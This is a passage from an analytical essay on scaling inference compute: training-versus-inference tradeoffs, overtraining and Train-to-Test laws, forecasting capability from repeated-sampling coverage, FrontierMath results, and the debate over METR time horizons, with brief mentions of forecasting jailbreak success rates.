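*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, reports the differences between the two models as relative changes in accuracy. With revisions, the small model's accuracy ranged from 28% above the large model's to 37% below it. With search, it ranged from 19% above to 53% below. Both methods did worst on hard problems at high *R*.

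The conference version also counts the verifier's FLOPs, which the 2024 version left out. The verifier is as large as the model it checks, so including it doubles the inference FLOPs, and the rule becomes *M* + 1.5(*M* − 1)/*R*. The three multipliers stay the same, but they now correspond to *R* = 0.08, 0.40 and 11.

I think this correction is incomplete because it also doubles the large model's inference FLOPs, even though that model answers only once and needs no verifier. Counting the verifier only where it is used would halve the small model's allowance at the original values of *R*, to 129, 32 and 8 times.

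The comparison also leaves out the compute used to sort problems by difficulty, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge. Sorting took 2,048 samples per problem, about eight times the largest allowance in the comparison. The main comparison sorted problems with the answer key, which a deployed system wouldn't have. In separate tests, sorting by a verifier's scores worked nearly as well, but it needed the same 2,048 samples. The results therefore show what a small model could do if a method that used little compute could predict difficulty, and they are weaker evidence about what it would do in practice.

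### Other estimates of the exchange rate

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and inference compute before reasoning models existed. Jones trained agents to play the board game Hex with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Increasing training compute tenfold allowed compute during play to be cut about 15-fold without weakening play. Jones had expected compute during play to be much cheaper than training compute, and suggests that it substitutes so well because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

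Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several methods of trading training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table, which gives their estimate of the largest trade each method allows. The factors below restate the table's orders of magnitude as multiples.

| Method | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute |
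|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Search in games | 40 times more | 40 times less |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

Their rule of thumb is that a method can reduce either training or inference compute tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Repeated sampling, when verification takes little compute, allows by far the largest tradeoff, but each tenfold reduction in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

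Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the estimate on recent models. To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300, fewer by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (the post gives 1.4). The saving in FLOPs is probably smaller, because the models with more training compute are probably larger and so use more FLOPs per token. If they had 3.2 times the parameters, as the Chinchilla law would suggest for a tenfold budget, the factor in FLOPs would be only about 4.5. Each token figure averages the top ten models in its band, so differences between developers and release dates also affect it.

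Two models can also differ much more in training compute than in the compute needed to run them. Ruiloba Portilla compares two open models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger took nine times as much compute to train but activates only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). For short texts, the compute that produces one answer from the larger model produces about 1.4 from the smaller, but the larger scored higher at every token budget tested. Almost all the compute the smaller model saves is in training, and only the developer benefits from that saving.

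### Dividing a budget between training and inference

Epoch AI uses the exchange rate between training and inference compute to derive a rule for dividing a total compute budget between them. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOPs) for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times more training compute would let it use a tenth of the inference compute with no loss in answer quality. Making that trade brings both to 10 zettaFLOP and reduces the total from 101 to 20.

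In general, let β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute. Starting from *T* for training and *I* for inference, every point along the trade has the same quality and a total of

*T* × 10^(β*u*) + *I* × 10^(−α*u*),

where *u* is how far the laboratory moves towards training. If the starting point is already the cheapest, the derivative at *u* = 0 must be zero, which gives β*T* = α*I*. Training should therefore take a share α/(α + β) of the total, and inference β/(α + β).

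Epoch AI's worked example has 300 zettaFLOP and an exchange rate at which ten times more training saves a hundredfold in inference (β = 1, α = 2). An equal split gives 150 to each. Raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and lowering inference by 0.2 keeps the quality the same and reduces the total to

150 × 10^0.1 + 150 × 10^−0.2 ≈ 283 zettaFLOP.

The equal split was therefore wasteful. Under the rule, 200 goes to training and 100 to inference, and the same move from that split would raise the total from 300 to 315.

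But the equal split wasted only about 6%, so a laboratory doesn't need to know the exchange rate precisely. At Jones's rate for Hex, 54% of the budget would go to training. The best split would be as uneven as ten to one only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and Epoch AI finds no support for that in Villalobos and Atkinson's table.

The rule also suggests which values of *R* are realistic. A training token takes three times as many FLOPs as an inference token, so a model that uses equal compute for training and inference processes three inference tokens for every training token. At *R* = 3 and *M* = 14, the rule gives a small model 27 times the inference compute. That multiple is closer to the one in Snell and colleagues' high-*R* case than to the one in their low-*R* case. In the high-*R* case, the larger model did best on all but the easier problems.

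The little evidence on how compute is actually divided between training and inference is old, but it suggests a roughly even split. Epoch AI starts from Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model at the time took roughly 10 trillion tokens, so *R* was about 3.6. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites reports that inference took 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and 65% of the energy for a language model at Meta in 2022.

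Inference can still dominate for a popular model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues calculate that about 137 million requests to BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, would produce as much carbon emissions as building and training it did. A service with a billion requests a day would reach that number in a little over three hours. By Epoch AI's reasoning, a developer who expects such demand should put more compute into training until the two are comparable again. If inference still dominates after that, there are no known ways left to save inference compute. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way its conclusion could be wrong. The argument also assumes that developers can predict demand.

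### Training for lifetime demand

The usual way to move compute from inference to training is overtraining: the developer builds a smaller model and trains it on more data than the Chinchilla law recommends. Sardana and colleagues calculate how far to go. They fix the quality, measured by the loss on ordinary text, and choose the parameters *N* and training tokens *D* that minimise

6*ND* + 2*ND*_inf,

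where *D*_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. This reverses Hoffmann and colleagues' problem, which fixed the compute and minimised the loss. With inference included there is no closed formula for the answer, so Sardana and colleagues solve it numerically.

In one example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects inference demand of 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with more training data. It uses 2.4 × 10²² fewer FLOPs for inference and about 0.7 × 10²² more for training, so the total falls by 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 17%.

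The best model size depends on the expected inference demand. To match the quality of a 7B Chinchilla model with 100 billion tokens of demand, "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" recommends a small change, training a 6B model on 1.18 times as much data. To match a 30B model with 10 trillion tokens of demand, it recommends training a 13.6B model on 2.84 times as much data, which reduces total compute by 28%.

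These recommendations extrapolate the loss formula far beyond the data used to fit it, because Hoffmann and colleagues had mostly trained models on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling as the ratio increased, although only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. However, formulas fitted at typical ratios predicted too much benefit from extra data at extreme ratios, so overtraining helps somewhat less than the standard formula implies.

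Developers have been making models smaller relative to the Chinchilla recommendation, by about half every 15 months according to Ruiloba Portilla's estimate.

### Train-to-Test scaling

Sardana and colleagues assume that a model answers each request once. Roberts and colleagues add repeated sampling. Their Train-to-Test law predicts quality from the number of parameters *N*, training tokens *D* and samples *k*, and the developer picks the best combination subject to two limits:

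6*ND* ≤ *C*_train and 2*Nk* ≤ *C*_inf.

They fit two versions of the law. The first predicts a loss, the average over questions of −log(coverage at *k* samples):

*L*(*N*, *D*, *k*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *G*/*k*^γ.

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, and the last gives the benefit of sampling, with *G* and γ fitted to the data. If the model uses its whole inference budget, *k* = *C*_inf/(2*N*), and the last term becomes *G*(2*N*/*C*_inf)^γ, which grows with *N*. A larger model therefore has two disadvantages, fewer training tokens and fewer samples. The formula is simple but rigid, because going from one sample to ten lowers the loss by the same amount for every model.

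The second version predicts coverage itself. It starts from the Chinchilla loss *L*(*N*, *D*) and converts it into a mean success rate μ and a number ν that describes how tightly success rates cluster around that mean:

μ = θ₂ / (1 + exp(θ₁(*L* − θ₀))), ν = exp(θ₃ + θ₄*L*).

The five θs are fitted constants. Success rates then follow a Beta distribution with parameters μν and (1 − μ)ν, and coverage is

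1 − B(μν, (1 − μ)ν + *k*) / B(μν, (1 − μ)ν),

where B is the Beta function. This is the Beta formula for coverage from before, in different notation.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 of these from an earlier study of training laws and trained the other 21 themselves, on far more tokens per parameter. The tasks were four existing benchmarks and four sets of 1,000 simple questions written by AI models. Under both versions, the optimal model was much smaller and trained on much more data than under the Chinchilla law.

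The next table compares actual models, each with a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Coverage | Chinchilla-optimal model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 37M | 49.9% | 455M | 27.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 37M | 1.40% | 901M | 0.30% |
| SciQ | 37M | 1.20% | 611M | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy | 149M | 0.14% | 611M | 0.07% |
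| Simple knowledge | 84M | 14.6% | 901M | 5.8% |
| Simple reasoning | 37M | 57.9% | 901M | 18.4% |
| Commonsense causes | 37M | 8.1% | 901M | 1.4% |
| Spatial reasoning | 37M | 6.0% | 901M | 1.1% |

The overtrained model is ahead on all eight tasks. The inference budget allows 27 samples from the 37M model, 2.2 from the 455M model and 1.1 from the 901M model. The formulas work with fractional samples, although a real system can only draw whole ones.

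LAMBADA is the cleanest comparison. The training budget implies that the 37M model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and the 455M model on about 21 per parameter, almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio. On five of the other tasks, the 901M model was trained on about 5 tokens per parameter. A model nearer the Chinchilla ratio would have had twice as many samples and might have performed better.

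To test extrapolation, Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions of the law to only the 85 conventional models, then used them to predict the performance of the overtrained ones. The average relative error was 2.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the second. Both predicted somewhat better performance than the models achieved. Sardana and colleagues had found the same direction of error for extra training data.

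The advantage also persisted after fine-tuning on the three benchmarks with training sets, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell slightly. Roberts and colleagues connect this decrease to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. On SciQ, fine-tuning on the answers alone brought an overtrained 84M model to 66.8% and the best Chinchilla-optimal model to 57.6%. Before fine-tuning, the overtrained model's coverage was more than five times as high as the other's, so the relative gap shrank a great deal once both models could answer most of the questions.

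### How far the Train-to-Test law carries

Every model in the experiment has fewer than a billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ training FLOPs, almost 400,000 times the largest budget they tested. An error of a few percent within the tested range is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate so far beyond it. Training data could also run out. At 3,100 tokens per parameter, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would be enough for a model with only about 5 billion parameters.

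The measure of success favors small models more than most uses would, because it assumes that a perfect verifier finds the right answer among the 27 without using any compute. Factual questions usually have no such verifier, and choosing answers by majority vote instead could reduce the small model's lead substantially. Roberts and colleagues also calculated coverage from the probability that each model assigns to the exact reference answer, without generating any answers. A correct answer in other words therefore counts as a failure, which helps explain figures as low as 0.14% on a benchmark where guessing among the usual four options would score 25%.

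The inference limit, 2*Nk*, measures compute per token served and leaves out the lengths of the prompt and the answer. A long prompt favours the small model when it is read once for all samples, as the equal-cost rule showed, but a long answer favours the large one, because attention and memory traffic shrink less than the parameter count does as models get smaller. Roberts and colleagues leave a more exact measure of inference to future work. Until someone fits the law with such a measure, its conclusion that models should be overtrained is best supported for short answers that a program can check.

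The two limits are also separate, so a developer can't use the law to decide whether to move compute from training to inference. That decision depends on how many questions the model will answer over its lifetime, and *C*_inf covers only a single served token. A developer could decide by repeating the calculation for several pairs of budgets, multiplying the inference part of each by expected demand, and choosing the pair that reaches the required coverage with the least total compute.

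## Turning the curves into a capability forecast

With a few assumptions, we can extend a coverage curve to untested budgets and roughly estimate what a later model will do in a single attempt. Most of the uncertainty comes from the problems a model almost never solves, and from whether any method can recognise a correct answer among the wrong ones.

### The procedure

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many of 200 programming problems Llama 3 8B could solve if users spent 100 times as much compute on each problem as they do now.

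1. Fix the task set and the measure of success. Here, success means that the one program the system returns passes a thorough set of hidden tests.
2. Estimate the distribution of success rates from repeated samples, for example with the beta-binomial method. Suppose coverage is 60% at 100 samples and the best estimate of the exponent *b* is 0.2, with anything from 0.1 to 0.3 compatible with the data.
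3. Project the budget. Reading a 500-token prompt and writing 100 answers of 500 tokens takes about 8.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so the future budget is 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem.
4. Convert the budget into samples, which gives about 10,000. A system that stops at the first success needs fewer attempts on average for the same coverage, as Meir and colleagues showed.
5. Extrapolate, and give an interval. The miss rate is proportional to *k*^−*b*, so it falls from 40% to about 16% at *b* = 0.2. Coverage is then 84%, with a range of 75% to 90% for the other values of *b*.
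6. Apply the limit set by selection. If the system picks a program with weaker tests that accept 0.1% of wrong programs, accuracy levels off at about 71%.

The result depends heavily on the exponent *b*. Increasing the compute budget tenfold halves the misses at *b* = 0.3 but removes only a fifth of them at *b* = 0.1.

| Exponent *b* | Misses removed by a tenfold budget | Coverage at 10,000 samples | Accuracy after selection |
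|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 75% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 84% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 90% | 74% |

A modest error in the budget matters less. If the budget grew 50-fold or 200-fold instead of 100-fold, coverage at *b* = 0.2 would be 82% or 86%, respectively. Using 0.2 when the true exponent is 0.1 distorts the forecast as much as overestimating the budget tenfold. Errors in *b* also matter more in longer extrapolations, because they are multiplied by the logarithm of the budget's growth.

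The accuracy column follows from the earlier formula for a verifier with false-positive rate *f*. For a hard problem with success rate *p*, the chance that the returned answer is wrong levels off near *f*/(*p* + *f*). Averaging it over success rates whose density behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero gives

share of wrong answers ≈ Γ(1 − *b*) × miss rate at 1/*f* samples.

The gamma factor is only 1.07 at *b* = 0.1 and 1.30 at *b* = 0.3. A verifier that accepts one wrong program in a thousand therefore limits accuracy to slightly less than the coverage at 1,000 samples. In the example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raises coverage by nine points but accuracy by only about one.

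Step 6 is unnecessary when the person sampling can see whether an attempt has worked. This is often true of jailbreaking, where an attacker varies a harmful request until the model complies. Kazdan and colleagues tested their forecasting method on such attacks as well as on mathematics and code, because a company with hundreds of millions of users needs to know how often rare failures will occur. Their method assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from earlier refusals or agents that repair a program after reading its error messages. They could check forecasts only up to 10,000 samples, and they note that frontier laboratories need forecasts for counts several orders of magnitude higher.

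### A better model as a multiple of samples

A forecast usually has to allow for better models as well as larger budgets. If the older model needs *mk* samples to match the newer model's coverage at *k* samples, upgrading is equivalent to drawing *m* times as many samples from the older model. The same *m* applies at every *k* only if the two curves have the same shape on a logarithmic axis, which Brown and colleagues found to be approximately true within model families.

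If the newer model takes *r* times as many FLOPs per sample and the budget grows by a factor of *B*, a multiple of *m* makes the change equivalent to giving the older model *Bm*/*r* times as many samples. In the example above, a successor with *m* = 20 and *r* = 5 would make the 100-fold budget equivalent to a 400-fold one, and coverage at *b* = 0.2 would be 88% instead of 84%.

A forecaster can estimate *m* by finding where the older model's curve reaches the newer model's single-attempt score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives two such curves for the 290 private problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

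| Runs | GPT-5, solved at least once | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on these tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Matching that score would take slightly more than 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent or more than 32 runs of GPT-5. Perhaps no number of GPT-5 runs would be enough, since Epoch AI expected its curve to level off below 50%. The curves for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 probably differ partly because only ChatGPT Agent could search the web.

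When the curves have different shapes, *m* depends on the number of samples, *k*. If the older model's exponent is *b*₁ and the newer one's is *b*₂, *m* is proportional to *k*^(*b*₂/*b*₁ − 1). For the smallest and largest Pythia models on MATH, whose exponents are 0.194 and 0.370, every tenfold increase in *k* would multiply *m* by about eight. A multiple measured at one sample would greatly understate the upgrade at 1,000 samples.

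A forecaster who converts a model upgrade into an equivalent number of extra samples could get very different answers from the two Train-to-Test formulas of Roberts and colleagues. In the first, the benefit of sampling is a separate term, *G*/*k*^γ, so extra samples can make up for only a limited difference in model quality. Suppose γ is 0.3 and the upgrade lowers the loss by a quarter of *G*. One sample from the newer model is then worth 2.6 from the older, and ten are worth 100. Beyond 101 samples from the newer model, no number from the older one is enough. Under the second formula, the older model can reach any coverage below 100% with enough samples.

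### Many attempts now, one attempt later

A large enough multiple also lets forecasters estimate a successor's score from today's model. If one sample from the successor matches 32 from today's model, then the score from 32 samples today is a rough estimate of the successor's single-sample score. The forecaster needs an answer key to score the samples, but the successor's users won't need a verifier because it will give only one answer.

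Part of this improvement has a plausible mechanism. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the model never solves a problem, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. Coverage before training should therefore indicate which problems the model can learn to solve reliably.

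*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, code and visual reasoning before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained model could solve almost no problems that the original could not.

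These results suggest that heavy sampling can preview which problems a model will solve after training, but not what it will score. After training with each of six algorithms, single-attempt accuracy was still 42.6 to 43.9 points below the original model's coverage at 256 attempts. The two models' curves also cross, so no single multiple of the sample count describes the effect of training. One sample from the trained model is worth many from the original at *k* = 1, but less than one at large *k*.

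Coverage is more accurate for ranking candidates. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained models first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. They tested which score after the first stage best predicted single-attempt accuracy after the second, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. The next table shows the results when they varied only the worked solutions in the first stage. The first two columns of figures give the rank correlation with final accuracy. The last two give R², the share of variation in final accuracy that the forecast explained, which they calculated by fitting a straight line to half of the models and testing it on the other half.

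| Model | Rank correlation, one attempt | Rank correlation, 64 attempts | R², one attempt | R², 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

This is the best controlled evidence that heavy sampling predicts the success of later single attempts, but calibrating the line requires models that have already been through reinforcement learning, and each such run took up to five days. When Kang and colleagues instead varied the amount of data and the number of passes over it, coverage still ranked the Mistral models well (0.92), but R² was only 0.57. Their Qwen3 models ended up with nearly the same accuracy regardless of the first stage, so there was little difference to predict.

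The preview fails when training adds something that was missing from the model's own samples. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had higher coverage than the original model at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond the model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. After this training, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models had higher coverage at 256 attempts than the original models.

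### Did older models anticipate newer ones on FrontierMath?

FrontierMath offers a less controlled test with frontier models. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled its 32 GPT-5 runs with about 95 runs of other models. Together, these runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems in the first three tiers at least once, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that the same models would solve less than 70% even with unlimited further runs.

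Part of the evidence for that limit was a check on ten problems that no model had solved. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, and it solved none of them. But ten problems is a small sample. If a quarter of all the unsolved problems (about 11% of the benchmark) had been solvable within those extra attempts, a random ten would still have included no solvable problems about 6% of the time.

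The clearest comparison of old and new solutions comes from the harder Tier 4, which has 48 private problems. Models had together solved 13 of them before GPT-5.2 Pro was tested. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in one run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and 4 of the other 35. If its 15 successes had been spread at random, about four would have been among the 13. The earlier solutions were therefore a good but incomplete guide to which problems GPT-5.2 Pro would solve. Another version of GPT-5.2 was the first to solve at least one of the 13, so the comparison is not purely between old models and a new one.

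The pool needs enough runs to be useful. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across the two. A forecaster with only one of those runs would have missed two of the eight.

By June 2026, models had well surpassed the October pool. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Both scores are on a second version of the benchmark, released after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the audit corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five.

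Fable 5's 87% is about 248 of the 285 private problems now in those tiers, so at least 83 of its successes were outside the October pool of 165. Some or all of these could be on corrected problems, where a right answer would not have matched the old answer key. But in Tier 4, Fable 5 solved about 36 of 41 private problems. Models had solved 20 of the original problems by the time of GPT-5.4's test, and the audit corrected 12, so at least four of Fable 5's solutions were to uncorrected problems that no model had solved by then.

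I take this as evidence that results from heavy sampling are a useful forecast of progress over the next few months and a lower bound after that. Epoch AI's separate trend projection, that models would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, was correct on the second version of the benchmark, where all scores are higher.

### Predicting coverage from training compute

Heavy sampling requires a model that already exists. To forecast one that nobody has trained, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* relates coverage to training compute *C*, with separate constants for each number of samples:

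−log(coverage at *k*) = *E*₀ + *C*₀/*C*^α.

The term *E*₀ caps coverage because it does not shrink as *C* grows. The study fitted the formula to Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during training, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, *E*₀ fell from about 2 at one sample to almost zero at 100. The exponent α rose from 0.12 at one sample to 0.38 at 10,000, so extra training compute improves coverage faster when the model gets more samples.

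The backtest held out the model with the most training compute, Pythia-12B after 300 billion tokens, and predicted its coverage on GSM8K from models trained with less. Forecasts for one or 100 samples became reliable once the fit included a model with at least about 1/100 of the target's training compute. For 10,000 samples, the threshold was about 1/30. The relative error in −log(coverage) then levelled off at about 10% for one and 100 samples. If true coverage were 3%, a 10% error would mean a forecast of 2.1% or 4.3%. At 10,000 samples the relative error was larger, though below 100%. A large relative error can still be a small error in coverage when a model solves nearly every problem, because −log(coverage) is then close to zero. At a true coverage of 95%, an error of 100% would mean a forecast of 90% or 100%.

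The study tested two other predictors:

- Parameters and training tokens, entered separately, fitted the cheaper models more closely but predicted the most expensive one about equally well.
- The probability that a model gives to the benchmark's reference solutions also predicted about equally well. Its fitted constants were much more stable on GSM8K, settling with models 100,000 times cheaper than the target. On MATH they were stable over a factor of only about 100. This predictor needs access to the target model, so it can replace heavy sampling but can't forecast a model before training.

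The study also proves that the compute formula applies to models with the best balance of parameters and data, and it derives a penalty for other models. If both exponents in the parameters-and-tokens formula are 0.5, a model with a tenth of the optimal number of parameters and ten times the optimal number of tokens performs like a well-balanced model with about a ninth of its training compute. Many small models are deliberately overtrained, so a forecaster who enters their raw training compute into the compute formula will overestimate their performance.

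All these backtests stay within one model family, and the formula predicts poorly outside it. On MATH, *E*₀ was still about 0.45 at 10,000 samples, which implies that coverage cannot exceed 64%. Llama 3 8B Instruct, with about 33 times the training compute of the largest Pythia model, reached 98%. It also far exceeds the fitted single-sample ceiling on GSM8K, which is about 14%. Llama 3 8B Instruct had better training data and further tuning, and the formula accounts for neither. The formula is therefore better suited to forecasting a larger model built by the same recipe, and its ceilings apply only to that recipe.

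### Common mistakes

Forecasts extrapolated from scores near a benchmark's ceiling can easily be too high or too low. At 98% coverage on 128 problems, two or three problems determine both the miss rate and the slope, and some of those may have wrong answer keys. A problem with a wrong key looks like one the model never solves, which flattens the curve. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of FrontierMath problems when it interpreted its 70% limit, but the audit later found errors in 42%. Some of the flattening in GPT-5's curve may therefore have come from errors in the benchmark.

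Assuming a power law can also lead a forecaster to underestimate risk. Schaeffer and colleagues examined jailbreaking data in which attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law predicts. Every harmful request in the set eventually worked, so there were no near-impossible cases to slow the curve.

When coverage follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, each equal gain takes more samples than the last. If coverage rises by five points for every tenfold increase in samples, the first five points take 9 extra samples, the next five take 90 and the next five take 900. Coverage rises steadily over time only while the budget grows by the same factor each year. The line may also bend. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points to GPT-5's result on FrontierMath. The same gain from each further doubling would have given 56% after 32 runs, and a power law fitted to the misses in the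 first two runs would have given 53%, but the actual figure was 46%.

Forecasters can easily count cheaper inference twice. Suppose spending per problem stays constant and the price per token falls tenfold, because hardware became 3.2 times cheaper per FLOP and a new model needs 3.2 times fewer FLOPs per token. The user gets ten times as many samples. A forecaster who raises the FLOP budget tenfold because of the price, and then divides by the new model's lower FLOPs per token, predicts 32 times as many. At *b* = 0.3, this mistake lowers the predicted miss rate by a further 30%. Forecasters make the same mistake when they take a trend in the cost of reaching a fixed score, which already includes better models, and multiply by a further factor for model upgrades.

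Finally, a test may allow less compute than a determined user would use. Epoch AI's usual limit on FrontierMath was 100,000 tokens per problem, and GPT-5 scored 25% while exceeding the limit on 3% of problems. With a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, which Epoch AI has since adopted, it scored 29% and never ran out. The lower limit can directly explain at most about three points of the four-point difference, and the rest may be chance. Repeated attempts made a larger difference, as the share of problems solved rose from 29% in one run to 46% across 32 runs. For someone who can check answers, or who needs to succeed only once, 46% is a closer estimate than 29%.

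## How much recent progress came from larger inference budgets

Newer models score higher than older ones partly because they give better answers with the same computation and partly because they use more computation on each task. A forecaster who extends the trend has to separate these causes because they have different limits. A developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over every later use, but inference costs money on every task.

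Suppose training costs $1 billion and the model completes 10 billion tasks at $1 of inference each. Training then adds 10 cents per task, for a total of $1.10. A tenfold increase in training cost would raise the total to $2 per task, while a tenfold increase in inference cost would raise it to $10.10. A hundredfold increase would raise it to $11 for training or $100.10 for inference. If a person would do the task for $20, only the hundredfold increase in inference cost would make the model more expensive than the person.

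### The headline trend and its token budgets

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. It measures how long a task takes a skilled human when a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

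METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the standard procedure before that update. METR paid professionals to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. It ran each model six times per task, up to a token and time limit, and fitted a curve relating success to human time. It then checked whether the model had enough tokens.

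METR (2026) notes in a review of ability metrics that the original study set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do. But if newer models can use more tokens before their success rates level off, the trend reflects both better models and larger budgets.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested a different weakness, uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore fairly robust to this uncertainty, but the reanalysis doesn't show how much of the growth came from using more tokens.

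Most of the gain from a larger inference budget has to come from longer runs, because repeated attempts alone add too little. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect verifier, choosing the best of its runs would raise success on these tasks only from about half to about two thirds.

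### Ord's argument and Greenblatt's distinction

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the headline trend overstates how soon models will become useful because it ignores rising inference costs. If models solve harder problems by using more inference compute, users must pay for that compute on every task, so such progress can continue only until the model costs more than the work is worth.

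In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that inference costs can rise for two reasons. A model may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or its cost may be rising relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second kind of increase brings the model closer to its price limit.

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. An older model completes one-hour tasks for $2 each, and its successor completes ten-hour tasks for $20 each. Task length and spending per task have both grown tenfold, so the model still costs 2% as much as a person, and the same increase could be repeated many times without reducing its price advantage. If the successor instead needed $500 for a ten-hour task, it would cost half as much as a person, and doubling that share would make it as expensive as a person.

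Greenblatt expects each model's cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, as it does for a person, and then much faster as the model nears its limit. A better model mainly extends the proportional part. He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from extending this part, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably required far more computation relative to human cost. His graphs illustrate the idea with invented numbers, so they are not evidence for it.

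Ord's response used METR's cost data. At low budgets, some models' time horizons grew much faster than spending, which supports treating that range separately. But the curves of several OpenAI models crossed, so the newer model was not cheaper at every task length. Models' most economical budgets also seemed to be rising, as did the budgets at which they stopped improving, even when measured per hour of human work.

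Greenblatt answered that these curves come from stopping a run early, which understates what a model could do if it knew its budget from the start. An agent that saves an important step for the end gets no credit at low budgets. This objection is sound. METR similarly notes that partial results from one long run match those of separate shorter runs only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. The curves are therefore weak evidence about the smallest budget a task requires, and neither side had the measurements to settle the question.

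### Progress at a fixed budget

*More compute, more capability*, a later study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides better evidence. It varies the token limit for each model and also compares successive models at the same limit. Its main tasks are narrow cybersecurity exercises, and it measures time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%.

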